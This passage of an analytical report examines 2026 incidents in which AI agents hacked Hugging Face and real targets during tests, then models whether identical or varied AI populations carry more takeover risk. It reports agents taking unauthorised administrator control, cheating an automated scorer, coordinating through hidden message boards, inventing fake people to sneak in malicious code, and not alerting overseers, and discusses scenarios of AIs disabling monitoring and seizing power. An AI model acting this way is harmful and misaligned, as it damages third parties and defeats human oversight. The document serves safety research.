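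| 5 July | The software store had crashed, and agents had taken administrator control of it | Took the store offline, made partial fixes and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 19 July | Unusual activity inside OpenAI's own systems | Stopped the test and, on 20 July, found the link to Hugging Face |

The third response shows why d is hard to raise. OpenAI moved to a fresh copy of the store on 6 July, which wiped the old messages, but two days later the agents had a new message board. OpenAI reports that the model behind most of the activity had been trained while the earlier board existed, and that training had sometimes rewarded agents for using tools in unintended ways. Deleting the messages didn't remove what the model had learned. Under the detection formula, a failure either ends the series or changes nothing, but here the response closed one route and left agents already inclined to look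 for another.

OpenAI took nine days to connect the attack on Hugging Face, which started on 11 July, with its own agents. By then the attack was over. Most of the agents had stopped early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators could not establish, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. It announced the breach on 16 July. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI noticed only after somebody had notified the FBI. No agent raised the alarm, and according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*, only a handful of the 1,200 considered telling OpenAI.

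Hugging Face was quicker, and the number of agents seems to have helped it. ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla*, a Finnish report on a talk by Hugging Face's founder Thomas Wolf, says that the company's security team first noticed a large number of simultaneous attacks. Some were clumsy, but their number soon made it clear that this was no ordinary human intruder. Many simultaneous attackers leave defenders less time to react, but they are also easier to notice.

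The effects of the attempts outlasted the agents that made them. In a separate test on 19 July, another internal OpenAI model found material that earlier agents had left in the store and used it to regain administrator access.

An agent that admitted defeat on OpenAI's test got the same failing mark as one caught cheating, so an agent with an impossible task had no reason not to try cheating. This comes from an analysis by the computer scientist Brad Knox and two co-authors, summarised in Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, a Romanian article that draws on Fortune.

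The eventual response was large. By 25 July OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible, along with models derived from it. It also delayed the release of its next model, Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). But this ended only one model's attempts. Anthropic and Meta disclosed in the following weeks that their own models had hacked real systems during tests. Financiarul relays a count of more than 100 such incidents across the leading developers, and reports that by mid-October OpenAI had cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra and suspended the training of its most advanced systems.

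### Ten runs out of 122

Such behaviour was unevenly spread in a smaller incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking exercise that seven models attempted 122 times in all, with open internet access and some safety filters switched off. In ten of these runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Unauthorised actions |
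|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The overall rate is 8% of runs, but it is 21% for Mythos 5, 3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for the rest. Most of the actions were part of one Mythos 5 agent's attempt to slip malicious code into a public software project, in which it invented several people to vouch for it. A tester who had run only the other five models would have concluded that the exercise was safe. Similarly, about 95% of the agents involved in the Hugging Face attack were copies of one internal model. The total number of AI systems in use is therefore a poor guide to the risk.

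The ten runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same exercise, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. The rates for each model are also rough because there were so few cases. In some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the exercise within the rules, and AISI can't be sure when the agents knew their targets were real.

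AISI contained the incident within about an hour of the alert on 28 July, but the agents had been active since 25 July. The reaction time in the formula therefore includes the three days before anyone noticed. In the most serious case, the attempt failed because a maintainer of the software project rejected the code. AISI judged that several of these outcomes depended more on alert people than on any technical barrier.

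### What people concluded

Cotra, one of the three investigators, published a personal view in the week the report came out. She compared the incident with the cheating known six months earlier, in which single agents altered a test or opened an answer file. She felt that the incident was more than halfway from that cheating to a full AI takeover, one that would begin with control of the AI company itself. She expects that within about six months agents will be able to run a hidden operation inside a company. She is not forecasting a takeover in that time, but she thinks such an operation could recruit later, more capable models, disable the monitoring and gain power as the company handed over more of its work.

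Cotra also suspects this may have been the last clear warning. The agents were trying to deceive an automatic scorer, and she thinks they could easily have focused on deceiving people instead. Better agents would then both raise p and lower d. In the detection formula, raising p from 0.1% to 1% and lowering d from 10% to 1% increases the chance of eventual success from 1% to 50%.

Her "more than halfway" is an impression that isn't based on any scale. The agents were trying to get a passing mark, and nothing in the records shows that they were trying to take control of OpenAI. At the other extreme, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, still puts the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI at "close to zero". Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026) notes that this is also a personal estimate, and that measuring failures of this kind doesn't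 give a rate for future catastrophes.

Before the investigations, sceptics argued that the word "rogue" didn't apply. Newport, in *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue?*, described the break-in as the kind of odd but logical plan that language models often produce, and the experts Scientific American interviewed in July also rejected the idea of a rebellion. Newport's account of one model with a quirky plan doesn't fit 700 agents dividing up the work, but he may still be right that no hostile intention was needed.

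Parmy Olson's *Don't be seduced by the language of AI* (2026), written after both reports, objects to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's description of the agents as a civilisation and a conspiracy. She argues that such words suggest minds and motives, and distract from a company whose safeguards were inadequate. The four warnings support her on the safeguards. But the best-of-many argument depends only on how many tries the agents make and what happens after each failure, not on whether they wanted anything. If the main fault was human, better procedures could raise d quickly, though commercial pressure could lower it again.

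OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario" that needed impossible tasks, unusually persistent models and messages between agents all at once. In preliminary experiments, the tendency to break into outside systems fell more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the instructions and software that customers get. That is a large improvement if it holds up outside OpenAI's own tests, but roughly a hundred times as many runs would cancel it.

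## Is a population of identical AI systems safer than a varied one?

Identical AI systems are safer if one bad system is enough for a catastrophe, but varied systems are usually safer if a catastrophe takes most of them acting together. Suppose there are ten AI systems, each with a 10% chance of being misaligned, which here means having goals its developers didn't intend and being willing to attempt a decisive act for them. On average one of the ten is misaligned, however alike they are, but if they are identical, it is much more likely that either none or all of them are misaligned.

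| How alike the ten systems are | At least one misaligned | More than half misaligned | All ten misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 65% | 0.01% | 1 in 10 billion |
| Correlation of 0.5 (beta-binomial) | 26% | 7% | 1.3% |
| Identical | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The correlation in this table is in what the systems would attempt, not in how well they would do it. Copies of one model are probably more alike in their goals than in how lucky their attempts are. If those goals are bad, many copies may make attempts that succeed or fail partly independently.

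### The danger function

The danger function gives the probability of catastrophe for each share of AI systems that are trying to cause it. A post on an AI safety forum proposes a simple version, d(x) = c·x^η, where x is that share, c is the probability of catastrophe if all the systems try, and η (eta) sets the shape of the curve. If η is above 1, the curve is convex. It starts flat and gets steeper, so a few bad systems add little danger. If η is below 1, the curve is concave, and the first few bad systems add the most danger. With c = 1 and half the systems trying, the probability of catastrophe is 25% for η = 2 and 71% for η = 0.5.

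The post combines this curve with a cause that all the systems share. Their common training turns out misaligned with probability p. Each system then departs from the common result with probability ε (epsilon), independently of the others, so ε = 0 means that all the systems are alike. In a large population, the misaligned share is close to 1 − ε if the common training went wrong and close to ε if it went right. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives

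risk = p·c·(1 − ε)^η + (1 − p)·c·ε^η.

If p = 0.2, c = 1 and the systems are identical, the risk is 0.20 for any η. Now suppose one system in ten departs from the common result.

1. With η = 2, the first term is 0.2 × 0.9², or 0.162, and the second is 0.8 × 0.1², or 0.008. The risk falls to 0.17.
2. With η = 0.5, the first term is 0.2 × √0.9, or 0.19, and the second is 0.8 × √0.1, or 0.25. The risk rises to 0.44.

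The table extends the calculation to other values.

| Shape of the curve | ε = 0 | ε = 10% | ε = 20% | ε = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| η = 0.5 (a few bad systems suffice) | 20% | 44% | 54% | 71% |
| η = 1 (a straight line) | 20% | 26% | 32% | 50% |
| η = 2 | 20% | 17% | 16% | 25% |
| η = 3 (nearly all must be bad) | 20% | 15% | 11% | 13% |

Even when the curve favours some variety, adding more can raise the risk. With η = 2, the risk is lowest at ε = 20%. Beyond that point, the bad systems that appear when the common training went right add more risk than the good ones remove when it went wrong.

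The formula also makes variety look worse than it is, because it changes the average as well as the spread. When p is below one half, random departures turn more good systems bad than bad ones good. At ε = 10%, the average share of misaligned systems rises from 20% to 26%, which explains the whole increase in the η = 1 row. The average stays at 20% if 10% of systems depart when the common training went wrong but only 2.5% depart when it went right. The risk is then 16% for η = 2, 20% for η = 1 and 32% for η = 0.5. In general, at a fixed average, variety lowers the risk if the curve is convex and raises it if the curve is concave.

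The best-of-many argument implies that the risk of catastrophe is a concave function of the share of systems that make an attempt. Suppose a share x of n systems each make one attempt, and each attempt succeeds independently with probability s. The probability of catastrophe is then 1 − (1 − s)^(nx), which rises fastest when x is small. With a thousand systems and a 1% chance per attempt, the risk is already 63% when a tenth of the systems make an attempt. In this case, identical systems would give a total risk of 20%, and varied systems with the same average x would give about 38%. If s is only one in a million, the curve is almost straight, and variety makes hardly any difference at a fixed average x.

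The curve becomes convex if sound systems interfere with the bad ones. Suppose each attempt's chance of success is also proportional to x, because a larger share of bad systems leaves fewer sound ones to stop them. The expected number of successes is then proportional to x², which is equivalent to η = 2 as long as successes are rare.

### What a few good or bad systems can do

People who value variety argue that a few sound systems can prevent a catastrophe. A sound AI could tell people about a conspiracy, point out a hidden flaw in another system's code, or save evidence before a bad system deletes it. It could also do its best on a test that the others are deliberately failing, which would reveal the abilities they are hiding. Even if two AIs accuse each other and nobody can tell which is lying, people learn that at least one is bad.

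However, a few bad systems may be able to cause a catastrophe no matter what the safe ones do. One AI could copy itself to outside computers, blackmail someone, corrupt later models' training data, or release a biological weapon. According to the forum post, the curve is probably convex, but leaked secrets, sabotaged research and blackmail are serious points against this. The answer may also depend on the act, since releasing a pathogen might take one system, while holding power probably takes many.

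The first idea works only if safe systems notice the unsafe ones and can stop them. The blog post *“Redundant” AI alignment* simulates this. Each AI has a random capability and some chance of going out of control, and the other AIs try to shut it down if it does. If only the strongest of the others counts, an out-of-control AI escapes whenever it is the most capable of all. Adding more AIs then doesn't help, and it does harm if more capable AIs go out of control more often. If the others can combine their capabilities perfectly, adding more AIs almost always helps.

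For the cases in between, the simulation gives each AI an average 5% chance of going out of control. It also assumes that cooperation gets less efficient as more AIs join and that escaping is usually easier than catching. With ten AIs of fairly similar capability, the risk of catastrophe is 15% or less with 95% confidence, and with 200 it is very probably below 1%. Ten AIs are no clear improvement on one by this measure, because a single AI would have about the same 95% limit under the same assumptions. Once the AIs' capabilities differ much more, risks above 10% remain quite likely even with 200.

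In the simulation, each AI goes out of control independently of the others, so the results don't apply to identical systems. If all 200 went wrong together, none would be left to shut the others down, and the average risk would be back at 5%. Dung and Mai (2025) make a similar point about safety techniques. Developers often combine several imperfect ones so that if one fails, another still protects people, but how much this helps depends on how correlated the failures are.

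### One superintelligence or many

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask a related question in a draft on what they call the polarity problem, which is whether one superintelligent AI or many will shape the future. They imagine that each new AI has a 10% chance of being aligned with human values. If one AI defeats all the others, humanity has a 10% chance of a good outcome, whereas if a large population survives, about a tenth of it is on humanity's side. They tentatively prefer the large population, because people could gain influence through alliances, as small countries do. They concede that a long war between AIs could harm people as bystanders.

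The danger function shows how much this depends on the strength of the aligned tenth. If c = 1, a single AI gives a 90% risk and the population gives d(0.9), which is 81% for η = 2 and 48% for η = 7. The improvement is small unless the aligned tenth can do a great deal for people. The argument also requires the AIs' alignment to vary independently. If they are all alike, there is a 90% chance that all are misaligned, and the population is no safer than a single AI.

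Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also calculate when a population would survive its first attacker. In the basic version, the first AI disables the second if preparing an attack takes less time than the second AI's lag plus the time the second AI needs to build a defence. If the lag is ten times as long as the preparation, the first AI is nearly certain to win. In another example, where preparation takes twice as long as the lag and defences are quick to build, its chance is about 0.3%. Adding more AIs discourages attacks, since an attacker has to defeat every rival and can't be sure that it is ahead of them. This is the opposite of the best-of-many argument, in which larger numbers make a decisive act more likely.

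They don't conclude that people should start more AI projects. More projects would make it harder to agree never to build such systems, and harder to detect and disable a dangerous one. Varied systems would also be harder to align with a single method.

Opponents of many independent projects compare each new project to drawing a ball from an urn that contains safe and dangerous AIs. If one dangerous ball can cause a catastrophe, there should be as few draws as possible. The formula for at least one success applies again here, with a misaligned system in place of a successful attempt. The argument depends on attack being easier than defence. The same worry applies even if every AI obeys its owner, because owners vary too. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* ends with the hope that the first people to control a superhuman AI will see the danger, declare a worldwide moratorium on building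 and spreading such systems, and use their AI to enforce it.

### Will AI systems be alike?

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2020 that advanced AI systems would probably be alike, above all in whether they are aligned. He expected training a system to cost far more than running it, so a developer would run many copies and adjust them slightly for each job. Most other organisations would find it cheaper to buy access than to train a rival. Competitors would copy a method that had already worked, because a failed training run is expensive. Developers would also use the first advanced systems to help build the next ones, which would then have similar goals. By the time smaller and more reckless groups could build such systems, the leaders would be too far ahead for the newcomers' systems to pose much danger.

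If this is right, aligned and misaligned AIs will rarely exist at the same time. People could then not rely on good AIs to restrain bad ones, and almost everything would depend on whether the first advanced system was aligned. Hubinger also expects similar AIs to cooperate easily. If they were deceptive, they could wait and turn on people all at once, with no earlier failed attempt as a warning. In the formula above, ε would be close to zero and the risk would be p·c, so making the common training less likely to go wrong would help far more than limiting the number of copies.

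Several commenters disagreed. One expected AI systems to share algorithms but differ in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a particular job, and thought that alignment depends a good deal on fine-tuning. This commenter still expected the systems to be similarly aligned, because people would work to align every one. Hubinger answered that once a system is general enough, fine-tuning mostly directs it to a task without changing its goals. Another commenter suggested that a second developer might skimp on safety work that didn't improve performance, so that aligned and misaligned systems would coexist. Hubinger thought that copying the first developer's safety work would be the easiest and least risky choice.

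The history of technology doesn't settle the matter. One commenter pointed out that rival fighter planes in each world war had similar designs. But the Manhattan Project developed two different atomic bomb designs at once, and both worked.

Research on large neural networks gives Hubinger some support. Beyond a certain size, networks trained on different samples of data make more similar predictions as they get larger. But similar predictions don't guarantee similar goals, and nobody knows how small the remaining differences must be to stop mattering.

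The first commenter also disputed the claim about warnings, arguing that humans are very similar and still fail to coordinate, and that even exact copies might each want something for itself. This commenter guessed a 60% chance of an incident with major damage and a 20% chance of a failed takeover attempt, assuming that progress is gradual and that developers haven't solved the problem by the time AIs can do that much damage. Another commenter compared deceptive AIs to mutinous sailors, who have every reason to keep quiet until they can win. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 fit part of each account. Almost all were copies of one model and they quickly pooled what they found, but they didn't wait until nobody could stop them.

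Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes how AI systems could fail together without being copies of one another. Training favours systems that perform well, and an AI that wants influence will perform well in order to gain it. Such AIs could therefore appear in many places, doing useful work and looking harmless, while people come to depend on them. Eventually society could not recover from many of them failing at once, which Christiano calls a correlated automation failure. The AIs would then gain more from controlling what follows a catastrophe than from continuing to cooperate.

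Christiano expects the failure to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few automated systems would go wrong, and the disturbance would push others into conditions unlike their training, until many had failed. People would be unable to correct the mistake afterwards. If he is right, using models from different developers is only a partial defence, because the models would have gone through similar selection and would face the same crisis.

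### How much misaligned behaviour varies

Tests have found large differences between models. *AM-Bench* (2026) evaluated ten leading models in 35 scenarios that could lead an AI agent to misbehave. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro misbehaved 62% of the time on average and Gemini 3 Flash 55%, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost never did. No two models had the same pattern of weaknesses. In *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity* (2026), rates of misbehavior ranged from 22% to 98%, and some model families had opposite tendencies in a scenario about loyalty and one about self-preservation.

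The developer may matter less than these comparisons suggest. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) examined emails between AI agents that did business with one another. The share of misaligned emails had a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points between versions of one developer's models, but only about 2 points between developers' averages. Averages vary less than individual figures, but with five versions per developer, as in Anthropic's case, chance alone would make the averages differ by about 4.5 points. The developers therefore differed no more than random groups of models would. The figures for single models are rough because some models had very few observations (21 at the lowest). Every model sent at least one misaligned email in at least half of its runs.

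A developer's newest model could therefore behave quite differently from its predecessor, which counts against Hubinger's expectation that goals carry over from one generation to the next. But these tests measure how often models behave badly in staged situations, and two models that do so at different rates could still share the goals that matter for a takeover.

Research on emergent misalignment provides evidence about differences between training runs. Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes it misbehave in unrelated conversations. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested 12 open models from four families, repeating the training with different random seeds (the numbers that fix the random choices made during training). Only two showed the effect consistently across seeds. Larger models were more susceptible. The effect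 usually appeared when the model had nearly finished learning the narrow task, so developers could often avoid it by stopping training earlier.

Small differences in the training data matter too. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced emergent misalignment but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the examples. Earlier work had reported that a little further training makes such a model behave well again, but most of that apparent recovery vanished once Rao and colleagues controlled for response length. If alignment depends on details like these, two developers who follow the same recipe could get different results, and ε would be well above zero.

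Other experiments suggest that models with a common parent behave more alike. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compared three versions of a base model fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports examples. On the same 168 unrelated prompts, with eight answers to each, their rates of misaligned answers were 27%, 35% and 27%. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) found that the parent model's internal activity before fine-tuning could be used to predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards. Changing the training schedule didn't clearly improve alignment among versions that had learned the narrow task equally well. Both results suggest that a developer who makes a hundred variants of one base model gets far fewer than a hundred independent chances of a good one.

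Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, measured eight kinds of misaligned behaviour in eight open models fine-tuned on 13 datasets, and found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment could differ widely in what they did wrong. The three fine-tuned versions' nearly equal rates of misaligned answers therefore don't show that they misbehave in the same way, which weakens the case for treating them as copies of one another.

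Models from separate developers can also pick up the same tendency from shared training data. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) trained models on records of AI agents at work, which either Gemini or Claude had written from the same harmless instructions and tasks. Models trained on Gemini's records leaked information in 15.5% of tests and those trained on Claude's in 11.0%, compared with a baseline of 4.6%. Neither set made blackmail noticeably more common. If several developers train on one popular model's output, their systems could share a fault even if their base models are all different.

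These experiments show that copies with identical weights don't all behave alike. In the AI Security Institute's hacking exercise, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in 21% of its runs. A population of identical systems can therefore contain a few that act and many that don't, depending on their instructions and circumstances. None of the experiments measures p or ε, because nobody can test whether a system would attempt a takeover if it had a real opportunity.

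Circumstances can also make different models misbehave at the same time. In *AM-Bench*, misbehaviour was close to zero when a scenario contained neither a threat nor an opportunity, and most common in the Gemini models when both were present. A war or a large cyberattack could expose systems from every developer to a threat and an opportunity in the same week, as in the crisis Christiano describes.
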